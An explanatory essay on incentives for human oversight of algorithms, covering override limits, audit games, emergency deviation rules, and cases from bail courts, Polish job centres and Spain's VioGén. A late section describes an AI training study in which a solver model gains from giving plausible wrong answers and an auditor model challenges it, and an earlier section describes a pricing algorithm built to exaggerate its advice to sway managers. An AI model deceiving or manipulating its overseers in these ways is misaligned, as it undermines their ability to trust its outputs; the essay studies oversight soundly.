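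This comparison can reveal bias or bad judgement only if exceptions reflect the managers' choices. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same in their data as one who rejected them. Unattractive workplaces might then have both more apparent exceptions and more people quitting, even with perfect managers. The green applicants passed over also have to be about as good at one location as at another. The researchers ran further tests to limit both problems, but had no experiment in which some managers lost their discretion.

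There was also no sign that managers' exceptions brought in more productive workers in return for shorter service, though output per hour was available for only about a quarter of the hires.

The study is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often. It doesn't show that a ban on overruling it would have been best, because a manager's few strongest exceptions may have been worth making. A floor on the average score would let the manager keep those while giving up the weaker ones.

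### The bail judges who beat the algorithm

Bail decisions test more directly whether overrides add information. As the first section described, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better.

The court assigned cases nearly at random, so different judges had similar defendants. The researchers used this to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

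The method starts with all defendants whose risk scores fall below some cut-off. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct by 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, which is the rate the algorithm would have had if it released everyone below the cut-off. The researchers repeated the estimate for many cut-offs to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

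A uniform ban on overrides would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have lost the contribution of about six of the 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone. A uniform partial limit on overrides would be too loose for most of the judges and too strict for the best ones.

The better judges were hard to identify from their override rates or most other characteristics. They were spread across the full range of release rates and resembled the other judges in age, politics and experience. Both groups overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but this was the only notable difference in background.

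The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so the other information they used must have helped. The other judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

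A floor like Frankel's wouldn't separate skilled judges from biased ones, because both want to depart from the risk scores more than the floor allows. Judges' past results could help tell them apart. In Frankel's model, a firm can work out the right limit for a manager from the average test score and performance of that manager's previous hires. But managers who expect this may change whom they hire to earn more freedom, so Frankel suggests using pooled results to set a common rule. For the bail judges, a common rule would give up the advantage of knowing who is skilled. A court that set individual limits would also need many cases per judge, since some judges will look skilled by luck.

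Limits on discretion have one advantage over adjusting the blame for mistakes, which is that they restrict the damage from both bias and error. Frankel notes that the "bias" in such a model can represent an operator's tendency to overrate their own information.

### Free choice up to a limit

The rules so far assume that the principal never learns what the operator knew. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, let the principal pay to find out. The operator always wants a larger action than the principal, such as a bigger budget. Under a *threshold with an escape clause*, the operator can choose any action up to a limit. To exceed it, the operator must request verification, and then gets the action the principal would choose knowing the facts. Halac and Yared call the verification an audit, but "inspection" is clearer here because it comes before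 the action.

Suppose an operator can choose how long to pause the process line. The pause needed is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 60 minutes, and only the operator knows it. A pause that is too long or too short by *d* minutes costs the employer 0.02*d*², so a 10-minute error costs 2. The operator always wants a pause 10 minutes longer than needed. An inspection, which the employer pays for, reveals the right length.

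| Rule | Average loss if an inspection costs 0.5 | Average loss if an inspection costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses freely | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Limit of 50 minutes, no inspections | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Inspection before every pause | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Up to 5 minutes freely, inspection for anything longer | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Up to 10 minutes or exactly 50 freely, inspection for anything in between | 0.72 | 1.39 |

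Halac and Yared prove that a threshold with an escape clause is the best possible form of rule whenever inspections are cheap enough and worth using at all. Inspecting the long pauses also stops operators who need only a short pause from claiming to need an hour. Inspecting every case is never best, however cheap inspections are, because the mistakes in very short pauses do less harm than the inspections would cost.

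When an inspection costs 2.5, the last rule in the table does best. An operator who needs 15 minutes would prefer 25 but likes 50 even less than 10. Inspecting only the mid-length requests is therefore enough to keep that operator at 10 minutes, and the employer saves the cost of inspecting the longest pauses. If an inspection costs more than 3, the employer does better with the plain 50-minute limit.

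The odd rule works only if the employer keeps promises it will later want to break. An operator who needs 35 minutes has to get 40 after an inspection, or they would take the uninspected 50 instead. Once the inspection has shown that 35 is enough, the employer will want to grant only 35. Halac and Yared show that if the employer can't commit to granting more than the operator needs, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best way to use inspections, whatever they cost. They suggest that this may be why such thresholds are so common in practice, for example in company budgets and government deficit limits.

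Even under the simpler rule, the employer has to be somewhat firm if an operator loses nothing by requesting an inspection. With the 5-minute limit, the employer has to refuse extra time even when an inspection shows that the operator needs 8 minutes. Otherwise operators would also request inspections for short pauses.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

An emergency leaves no time for an inspection, so some laws let operators exceed their normal limits at once and answer for it later. The principal faces the same problem here as when an operator overrides a machine's recommendation, although these laws concern departures from rules.

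In the US, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the rules in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires, but must send a written report if the head of the aviation authority asks for one. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots the same right and duty.

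Nuclear plants have a similar provision in 10 CFR 50.54(x). In an emergency, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if that action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, as the NRC explained when proposing the rule in 1982. A companion rule, clarified in a 2008 NRC notice, requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. The plant must tell the regulator as soon as practical, and always within an hour, according to the reporting rule on eCFR. The newer rules for reactors licensed under Part 53, also on eCFR, have a parallel clause that applies only when no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent.

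Both provisions resemble an escape clause in which verification comes after the operator acts. This allows quick action, but the regulator can respond to an unjustified deviation only once it has happened. The threat of a later examination, rather than a prior inspection, must deter such deviations. It can do so only if investigators can reconstruct what the operator knew and operators expect consequences for abusing the exception.

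The nuclear rule is stricter than the one for pilots, who may never have to write a report. Under the nuclear rule, a second person may have to agree to the deviation, and the regulator always hears about it. A duty to report raises the operator's threshold for overriding, as the form did on the process line, but this should matter little when the danger is obvious.

### When the operator's bias is a reluctance to act

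An operator can want the same result as the principal and still use a system poorly, because acting takes effort. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels where an outside company's algorithm recommended room prices and managers decided whether to change them. Both the company and the managers gained from higher revenue, but changing a price took a manager time and attention and took the algorithm no effort.

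Managers changed the price for a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the algorithm changed its recommendation four times as often. When managers changed the price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. When they set their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a price change of only 0.72%.

In the model, the company makes the algorithm exaggerate its recommended price changes to get the managers' attention. If the best price is $10 higher than the current one, the algorithm recommends an increase of about $12. Managers expect this and discount the advice when they set prices themselves, but sometimes they simply copy the exaggerated price. The estimated exaggeration ranged from 5% to 50% across the hotels.

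Garcia and colleagues then estimated how much revenue the hotels lost through wrong prices. The managers reduced the expected loss by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the algorithm set the prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. These figures come from a model fitted to past prices and bookings, and no hotel actually let the algorithm set its prices. The model assumes that managers know exactly how much the algorithm exaggerates.

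The exaggeration points to a risk in another remedy for biased operators. Xu shows that a principal can sometimes do better by deliberately giving the operator a less informative prediction, but adds that people who notice, as the hotel managers seem to have done, may stop trusting the system.

At these hotels, the old price stayed in place whenever the manager did nothing, so a floor on the average score or a limit on overrides wouldn't have helped. About 80% of the estimated gain from full automation came from changing prices more often. Some pricing companies let price changes within a set range take effect automatically and require a person's approval for larger ones. A hotel could probably get much of the gain this way while still using the manager's knowledge for the biggest changes.

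## How audits and penalties change the equilibrium

Paying for correct outputs gives operators little reason to check once errors become rare. An employer can instead audit some decisions afterwards and penalise operators who skipped the check. The penalty applies whether or not the controller was wrong, so the incentive to check doesn't weaken as the controller improves. But audits cost money, and an auditor who expects to find only diligent operators would rather not audit.

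Suppose that for each decision on the process line, the operator either makes or skips the full check, and an auditor may examine the decision later. Skipping the check saves the operator 0.5 in effort but brings a penalty of 10 if the decision is audited. Each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 2 and always reveals whether the operator checked. Exposing a skipped check adds 20 to the auditor's payoff, perhaps as credit from the employer. Audits come too late to save a spoiled batch, and the auditor picks decisions at random, which may not be the best method.

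The table gives the operator's payoff and then the auditor's.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | −0.5, −2 | −0.5, 0 |
| Operator skips | −10, 18 | 0, 0 |

In a *pure-strategy equilibrium*, each side would do the same thing every time. None of the four combinations can last:

- If the operator checks and the auditor audits, the auditor can save 2 by not auditing.
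- If the operator checks and the auditor doesn't audit, the operator can save 0.5 by skipping.
- If the operator skips and the auditor doesn't audit, the auditor can gain 18 by auditing.
- If the operator skips and the auditor audits, the operator can gain 9.5 by checking.

The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, with both sides indifferent. Let *a* be the share of decisions that the auditor examines and *s* the share of checks that the operator skips. The operator is indifferent when the expected penalty for skipping equals the effort saved:

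10 × *a* = 0.5, which means *a* = 5%.

The auditor is indifferent when the expected credit from an audit equals its cost:

20 × *s* = 2, which means *s* = 10%.

Over 1,000 decisions, operators skip 100 checks and the auditor carries out 50 audits, which expose five of the skipped checks. The audits cost 100. The controller errs in two of the 100 unchecked decisions, so the employer loses another 200.

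Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, points out that a mixed strategy can also describe a population in which each person behaves consistently, so no individual has to randomize. If one operator in ten never checks and the other nine always do, an auditor who can't tell them apart faces the same odds as if every operator skipped a tenth of the checks. Rasmusen also notes that such equilibria have a weakness, because an indifferent party has no positive reason to keep to exactly the right odds. Real audit and skipping rates would probably vary around these values.

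### A larger penalty may change only the audits

The penalty appears only in the equation for the audit rate. If the employer doubles the penalty to 20, the audit rate falls to 2.5% and operators still skip 10% of checks. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, proved this for a general game between the police and the public, in which a higher fine for speeding does not change how much people speed.

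At first, the larger penalty works. With audits still at 5%, skipping a check carries an expected penalty of 1 and saves only 0.5, so operators start checking. The auditor then finds nothing and cuts back, and operators start skipping again. The process settles once the audit rate has halved to 2.5%. The employer spends less on audits, but as many errors get through as before.

Tsebelis argues that the usual intuition comes from treating a rational opponent like the weather. People staying at home doesn't change the chance of rain, but police have less reason to patrol when nobody speeds. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who found a footprint and realised he was not alone.

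Making it easier to comply also doesn't reduce the share of checks that operators skip. If a better display halves the effort of a full check to 0.25, audits fall to 2.5% and operators still skip 10% of checks. Tsebelis makes the corresponding argument about welfare policies that make crime less attractive.

Paying operators a bonus when an audit shows that they checked can increase skipping if the money comes from the auditor's budget. If the employer pays a bonus of 10, audits fall to 2.5% and skipping stays at 10%. If the bonus comes from the auditor's budget, auditing a diligent operator costs 12, so the auditor is willing to audit only if operators skip at least 40% of checks. Skipping therefore rises from 10% to 40%.

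To reduce skipping in this game, an employer has to change the auditor's payoffs. Halving the cost of an audit or doubling the credit for a catch would bring skipping down to 5%. Tsebelis similarly argues that, in organisations generally, larger rewards and penalties for subordinates let managers monitor less, but managers who want less misconduct should change the monitors' incentives.

The result holds only if the auditor gains nothing from the penalty. If the auditor's credit of 20 consisted of a fixed 10 plus the operator's fine of 10, doubling the fine would raise the credit to 30 and reduce skipping to 6.7%. But an auditor who keeps the fines also gains by accusing diligent operators.

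As indirect support, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak because a real deterrent effect could also be hard to detect in noisy crime data.

### Promising to audit anyway

The auditor in this game audits only when it benefits from doing so. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that Tsebelis's result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the employer announces that it will audit 5.1% of decisions and keeps to that rate whatever the audits find. Skipping a check then saves the operator 0.50 but carries an expected loss of 0.51, so operators check every time. With a larger penalty, the employer could get the same result with fewer audits.

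| Penalty | Can the employer commit? | Audits per 1,000 decisions | Checks skipped | Cost of audits | Loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | No | 25 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | Yes | 51 | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| 20 | Yes | 26 | 0 | 52 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, one more audit per 1,000 decisions takes an operator from skipping a tenth of the checks to skipping none. More importantly, the audits now continue even though they never catch anyone.

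Tsebelis argued that moving first makes no difference, because if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. This is true if the police are free to cut patrols later. The argument fits an employer who reviews the audit budget every quarter and cuts any audits that find nothing, while the other side of the dispute describes an employer who is committed to an audit rate.

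Moving first doesn't by itself raise the auditor's payoff. In Rasmusen's version of the auditing game, a tax authority gains 4 whenever it prevents or catches cheating. Suppose an audit costs 1, obeying the law costs the taxpayer 1, and the fine is 10. If both sides choose at the same time, taxpayers cheat 25% of the time and the authority's average payoff is 3. If the authority moves first but must audit everyone or nobody, it audits everyone, and its payoff is still 3. If it can commit to auditing a random 10% of taxpayers, nobody cheats and its payoff rises to 3.9.

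### When checking comes in degrees

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argue that even without commitment, the penalty is irrelevant only if the choices are all or nothing and the change in the penalty is small. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, confirms that small and large changes in the penalty can have quite different effects.

A penalty that is too small deters no one. If it is 0.4, operators do better by skipping a check even when an audit is certain, so they skip every check and the auditor catches them every time. Raising the penalty to 0.6 cuts skipping from 100% to 10%. Further increases reduce the number of audits but leave skipping at 10%.

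Adding an intermediate option produces another jump in operators' behavior as penalties rise. Suppose an operator can also take a quick look, which takes 0.2 units of effort and catches about 63% of errors, and the auditor earns a credit of 5 for exposing one. If the penalty for a quick look is 1, operators take one 40% of the time and otherwise make the full check, while the auditor audits 30% of decisions. Raising that penalty to 5 cuts audits to 6% but leaves quick looks at 40%. Once the penalty passes 6, operators stop taking quick looks and instead make the full check 90% of the time and no check 10% of the time. The share of errors that get through falls from about 15% to 10%.

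Now suppose operators can choose any share of errors to catch, with the effort rising as in the earlier model. The penalty and the auditor's credit are both proportional to the share of errors the operator would have missed. If every audit still costs 2, operators catch 90% of errors whatever the penalty, because the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing only at that share. But an audit team with a fixed staff may find each extra audit harder to fit in. If the cost of one more audit is 2 at an audit rate of 5% and rises in proportion to the rate, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 raises the share caught from 83% to 91% and lowers the audit rate from 8.3% to 4.5%.

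According to Franckx, Tsebelis later replied that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's results came from non-linear payoffs. These two cases support that reply, since operators can adjust their effort freely in both and only the auditor's costs differ. They also limit how far Tsebelis's original result applies, because audit costs that never rise are a special case.

### Audits that miss things, and penalties with a ceiling

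Real audits miss some skipped checks. Suppose an audit exposes a skipped check only 60% of the time. The expected penalty per audit falls to 6, so operators are indifferent at an audit rate of 8.3%. The auditor's expected credit for auditing a skipper falls to 12, so the skipping rate rises to 16.7%. An employer who can commit to an audit rate could bring the necessary rate back to 5% by raising the penalty to 16.7. Without commitment, the larger penalty would again reduce the audit rate and leave the skipping rate unchanged.

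*Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) also allows for false alarms, in which an inspector accuses someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose 5% of audits of diligent operators result in a false alarm. Operators now risk the penalty even if they check, so the audit rate needed to deter skipping rises to 9.1%. If the inspector commits to that rate, every operator checks, and all the penalties fall on innocent people, at a rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 decisions. Doubling the penalty halves the number of people wrongly punished, but each receives a penalty twice as large.

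If every operator checks, every adverse finding is false, and an auditor who knows this will be tempted to waive the penalty. If operators expect the auditor to waive it, they will stop checking. The auditor therefore has to commit to imposing the penalty as well as to auditing. A fair appeals process could weaken that commitment unless appeals succeed mainly for operators who did check.

In theory, an employer with unlimited penalties could spend almost nothing on audits. With a penalty of 1,000, it would need to audit only one decision in 2,000. Franckx notes that Becker, whose 1968 paper founded the economic analysis of crime, recommended this combination of heavy penalties and rare detection. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* finds the same problem with rewards. A buyer can always inspect less often by promising a larger payment after a good inspection, so no contract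 is best. In the paper, a best contract exists again if the buyer cannot commit to inspection odds, or if inspection can only lower the payment.

Employers can't fine workers 1,000 times what they gain from a moment's inattention. If the largest feasible penalty is *P*, a committed employer has to audit a share of 0.5/*P* of decisions, at an average cost of 1/*P* per decision. This is worthwhile only if the net benefit of a check exceeds 1/*P*. When the controller errs in 2% of decisions, the net benefit is 1.5, so any penalty above 0.67 is enough. At an error rate of 1%, the penalty has to exceed 2, and at 0.6% it has to exceed 10.

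Better automation makes audits harder to justify because each audit prevents a smaller loss, while the number of audits needed stays the same. It doesn't weaken the effect of audits on the operator.

### What can keep an auditor at work

An employer can make a promise to audit more believable by taking the choice away from whoever is tempted to save money by skipping audits. A fixed quota does this, as long as somebody outside the audit department enforces it. Software that selects each case for audit with a probability of 5.1% also works, if managers can't switch it off or leave the selected cases unexamined.

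A quota of audits can run out before the month ends. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. On the process line, an operator who knows that the auditor has used up the month's 51 audits has no reason to check until the next month. Holding a separate audit lottery for each decision avoids this problem, although the cost varies from month to month.

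A separate auditor who is paid for completing audits will also keep auditing when there is nothing to find. But the auditor, like the operator, has an incentive to skip the work, because approving a file without reading it takes less effort than auditing it. Rasmusen describes a cross-check in which two auditors examine the same thing independently and are rewarded only if their reports agree. Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but so is writing "checked" on every file, so the employer would still need to include some cases with known answers.

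The employer also can't judge auditors by how many skipped checks they expose. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) show in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* that high and low levels of monitoring can produce the same number of detected offences, because strict monitoring leaves fewer offences to detect. Suppose the effort of a full check is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across operators, and the penalty is 10 on the same scale. Operators skip 80% of checks if the auditor examines 2% of decisions, but only 20% if the auditor examines 8%. In both cases, the auditor exposes 16 skipped checks per 1,000 decisions. An auditor whose employer sees only that number will prefer to do 20 audits instead of 80.

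### Paying auditors for catches

Rewarding auditors for each catch, which seems to follow from Tsebelis's advice, reduces skipping when the auditor can't commit but can increase it when the auditor can. Andreozzi found that if the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. Andreozzi's later paper, *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (2010), reviews how economists have used the inspection game to model deterrence.

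This can happen with the varied operators in the last example. Suppose the auditor loses 2 on every unchecked decision, pays 2 for each audit, and earns a bonus for each skipped check the audits expose.

| Bonus for each catch | Checks skipped if the auditor can't commit | Checks skipped if the auditor commits to the audit rate that pays best |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5% |
| 36 | 5.6% | 25% |
| 90 | 2.2% | 40% |

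An auditor who can't commit to an audit rate takes the amount of skipping as given. A larger bonus makes auditing worthwhile even when few people skip, so audits continue until skipping is rare. An auditor who can commit knows that frequent audits would eliminate the offences that earn the bonus. With a bonus of 90, this auditor audits only 6% of decisions, although auditing 10% would stop skipping completely.

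An employer with a credible audit policy should therefore pay auditors for conducting audits well, whatever they find. Bonuses for catches make more sense where auditors decide case by case whether to look. If the employer doesn't know which kind of auditor it has, it could raise the bonus and compare the number of errors that get through before and after, which is a better guide than the number of catches.

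Andreozzi's 2010 model lies between these two cases. One long-term inspector faces a population of potential offenders who think only about the short run and are imperfectly rational. An employer with a changing workforce is in a similar position and has some reason to keep auditing even without a formal promise, because today's audits may affect how many operators skip later.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

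In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested whether people behave as the mixed equilibrium predicts, using 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds, with new groups of four in each round. In each group, the two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each had their own inspector.

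Each theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups had the low penalty first and others the high one, so that practice or fatigue couldn't explain any difference between the two conditions.

The game has the same structure as the one on the process line. Inspectors are indifferent when half of the potential thieves steal, whatever the penalty. Thieves are indifferent when the inspection rate is 5/6 (83%) with the low penalty and 5/25 (20%) with the high one.

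| | Low penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted thefts | 50% | 50% |
| Actual thefts | More than predicted | Fewer than predicted |
| Predicted inspections | 83% | 20% |
| Actual inspections | Fewer than predicted | More than predicted |

The higher penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than the equilibrium predicted. It also reduced thefts, which were predicted to stay the same. Both effects were highly significant, and the effect on thefts seemed stronger.

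The thieves responded sensibly to what the inspectors did. With the high penalty, the inspection rate stayed above 20%, the point at which stealing stops being profitable, so people who stole less were protecting their earnings. With the low penalty, the inspection rate fell short of the 83% needed to deter theft. The prediction may therefore have failed mostly because inspectors adjusted too little.

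Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who made random mistakes, either in what they learned about others or in how they made decisions. They concluded that people make both kinds of mistake, and that penalties deter crime because people are imperfectly rational.

The result suggests that an employer can reduce skipping by raising the penalty, even without formal commitment. If the penalty on the process line doubles to 20 and the auditor cuts audits only from 5% to 4%, the expected penalty for skipping is 0.8, and operators will check. It is unclear how long this would last. Participants had only 15 rounds at each penalty, and after each round they saw only what the people matched with them had done. An audit department that sees years of reports with no violations may eventually cut back as far as Tsebelis predicts.

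Theft is also more obviously wrong than skipping a check. Some participants may have refused to steal whatever the incentives, while operators who skip a check because they are tired may feel less guilt. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely than its size to carry over to operators.

### The same equations for AI models

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* trains two AI models together. A *solver* answers a problem and an *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer. The solver gains Ω from misbehaving, for instance by giving a plausible answer that is wrong. In equilibrium, the rates of good behaviour and auditing are

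- good behaviour = (*r*catch − *r*audit) / (*r*catch + *r*fp),
- auditing = Ω / (*r*A − *r*M).

Here *r*catch is the auditor's reward for a catch, *r*audit is what the auditor loses by running an audit, and *r*fp is the extra loss if the audited answer was sound. The difference *r*A − *r*M is what the solver loses when an audit exposes bad behaviour. On the process line, *r*catch is 20, *r*audit is 2, *r*fp is 0, *r*A − *r*M is 10, and the solver gains 0.5 from misbehaving. With these values, the equations give 90% good behaviour and 5% auditing, as before. If resentment from audited diligent operators raises *r*fp to 5, good behaviour falls to 72%.

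Training the models doesn't reliably lead to the equilibrium, so the researchers had a controller repeatedly choose among eight sets of rewards based on the results so far. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug.

With adaptive rewards, the share of problems for which the solver wrote a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds of training. With the better of two fixed sets of rewards, it ended at 59.8%. On 400 new problems from another benchmark, the share was 56.8% with adaptive rewards and 84% with a fixed reward for correctness. But with adaptive rewards the solver also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

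In the paper, an incentive is a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely, so the equations don't require either player to reason about incentives. Human operators can respond to an announcement before the first audit, so a credible promise is more useful with them than with models that learn only from the rewards they receive.

An employer also has much less freedom than the controller had. Employment law and contracts limit penalties, and staff would object to rules that changed 80 times and can resign if the penalties make the job unattractive. An employer also has to estimate how much effort a check takes by asking people who have a reason to exaggerate, so a sensible audit rate would be well above the minimum of 5%.

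## What audits should examine: overrides, acceptances or planted errors

The auditor in the last section picked decisions at random. An employer may prefer to audit only overrides, because they are few and each leaves a record. Even if no audit leads to a fine, an audited operator has to find the paperwork and explain the decision. Operators will try to avoid that burden, so auditing only overrides can lead them to override less often.

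Let *h* be the expected burden of justifying an override, and *g* the expected burden of justifying an acceptance, which means letting the controller's decision stand. An operator who otherwise shares the principal's losses stops the line when

100 × *p* + *g* > 10 × (1 − *p*) + *h*, which means *p* > (10 + *h* − *g*) / 110.

If operators must justify overrides, at a burden of *h* = 5, but not acceptances (*g* = 0), the probability of error above which they stop the line rises from 9.1% to 13.6%. An operator who puts that probability at 12% will then let the line run, and the principal's expected loss will be 12 instead of the 8.8 expected from stopping it. Equal burdens leave the threshold at 9.1%. If operators had to justify only acceptances, at a burden of 5, the threshold would fall to 4.5%. If that burden exceeded 7.8, an operator who had checked nothing would stop the line every time.

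Equal burdens don't mean equal numbers of audits. Suppose each audit takes operator time worth 10, operators stop the line in 2% of decisions, and the auditor can examine 20 of every 1,000 decisions.

| What the auditor examines | *h* | *g* | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stop | 10 | 0 | 18.2% |
| Ten stops and ten acceptances | 5 | 0.1 | 13.5% |
| 20 decisions picked at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.1% |
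| 20 acceptances | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9% |

Auditing ten stops and ten acceptances makes an operator far more likely to face an audit for stopping the line than for accepting, because there are 49 acceptances for every stop. Auditing only acceptances hardly changes the operator's threshold for stopping, because the burden of being audited is spread over so many of them.

Auditing every stop can also discourage checking. The operator in the earlier example loses 30 for each missed error and spends 0.5 in effort on a full check. Checking saves 0.6 per decision, so it is normally worthwhile. But if every stop triggers an audit with a burden of 10, finding errors adds an average burden of 0.2 per decision. The total of 0.7 exceeds the 0.6 saved, so the operator stops checking. With no stops to trigger audits, the auditor's records then show no problems.

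An auditor who looks only at stops would miss this operator in any case, because a rubber-stamped decision is always an acceptance.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two ways of recording what operators think in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Operators may have to explain why they reject an output, which makes *h* larger than *g* if they don't also have to explain why they accept one. Alternatively, operators can record their own judgement before they see the system's. This takes the same work whether or not they end up agreeing with the system, so it shouldn't move the threshold. It also gives an auditor a judgement to examine in every case, and an operator who hasn't looked at the evidence will do little better than guess. It adds work, and EDPS suggests it only for tasks that aren't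 time-sensitive.

### Audits after something goes wrong

An employer could audit only after a batch spoils, to find out whether the operator had checked. These audits cost nothing until a batch spoils. The employer also has less need to commit to them in advance, because people usually want an explanation after a visible failure.

The drawback is that an operator who skips a check faces an audit only if the controller was wrong. At an error rate of 2%, the penalty has to be at least 25 to outweigh the 0.5 saved by skipping. With random audits of 5% of decisions, a penalty of 10 is enough. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the penalty for audits triggered by failures has to rise to 250. These audits thus become a weaker deterrent as the controller improves, just as accuracy-based pay becomes a weaker incentive. If the employer can't impose a penalty above 10, these audits deter skipping only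 while the controller errs in at least 5% of decisions.

Investigating failures can also make operators too cautious. Suppose an operator sees evidence that puts the chance of an error at 8% and rightly lets the line run, but the batch spoils. If the investigation adds 25 to the operator's loss in time and worry, whatever it finds, the threshold for stopping falls from 9.1% to 10/135, or 7.4%, and the operator will stop the line the next time the evidence is the same. Needless stops aren't investigated, so nothing offsets this added caution. The employer can reduce the effect by keeping a record of what the operator saw, so that an investigator can quickly clear someone who decided sensibly.

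In some kinds of work, failures never come to light. If a job centre wrongly classes somebody as beyond help, nobody sees that the person might have found a job with training. Audits triggered by bad outcomes would not examine that decision.

### The Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The algorithm used 24 data points, some from an interview, and a clerk could accept or refuse the result. According to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results.

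The main reason was that clerks lacked time to look closely at each case. They also worried that their supervisors would hold it against them if somebody later questioned a decision. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, says the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

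Awkward rules and fear of repercussions raise *h*, whereas a lack of time makes checking harder. Making overrides easier to justify would have helped the clerks who had already spotted a mistake, but not those who never had time to look for one.

The low override rate doesn't seem to reflect confidence in the algorithm. In an official evaluation described by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Staff who think a system is useless are unlikely to believe it is right 99% of the time.

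The override rate may also have missed some disagreement. Clerks had to match each person's answer about their main obstacle to returning to work to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the computer would then have recorded an acceptance. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff at some centres may have adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person, but it does not say how or how often. To measure clerks' influence, an auditor would therefore need to examine the inputs as well as the final decision to accept or override.

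### The Spanish police and the 95% figure

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him for violence. In the version used from 2019, an officer recorded whether each of 35 risk indicators was present. The system then assigned one of five risk levels, which determined how much protection the woman received.

EDPS says an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that officials still put the rate at about 95%. The figure predates the current system, VioGén 2, which Spain's Ministry of Territorial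 Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) says has new indicators and better-calibrated algorithms.

The figure also covers only one kind of disagreement because, as Eticas explains, officers could raise a score but never lower it. If officers thought 5% of the scores were too high and 5% too low, they could change only the low ones, so the records would show 95% agreement instead of 90%.

Even the true rate of agreement wouldn't show whether officers were rubber-stamping, because they might have agreed with most scores for good reason. In 2021, 87% of VioGén's active cases were at the two lowest levels. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores at those levels. The other 13% of cases therefore accounted for 44% of the killings, so a killing was roughly five times as likely in a case with a higher score. The comparison is crude because the killings happened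 over several years. But women with higher scores were also supposed to get more protection, which should have narrowed the gap. An officer with no other information would have had good reason to take the scores seriously.

Yet about 8% of the women at the lowest risk level and 14% of those at the next level reported further harm. Some further harm is expected even if the scores are right, because low risk isn't zero risk, so an auditor would have to look at what officers knew at the time to tell whether they should have raised more of these scores.

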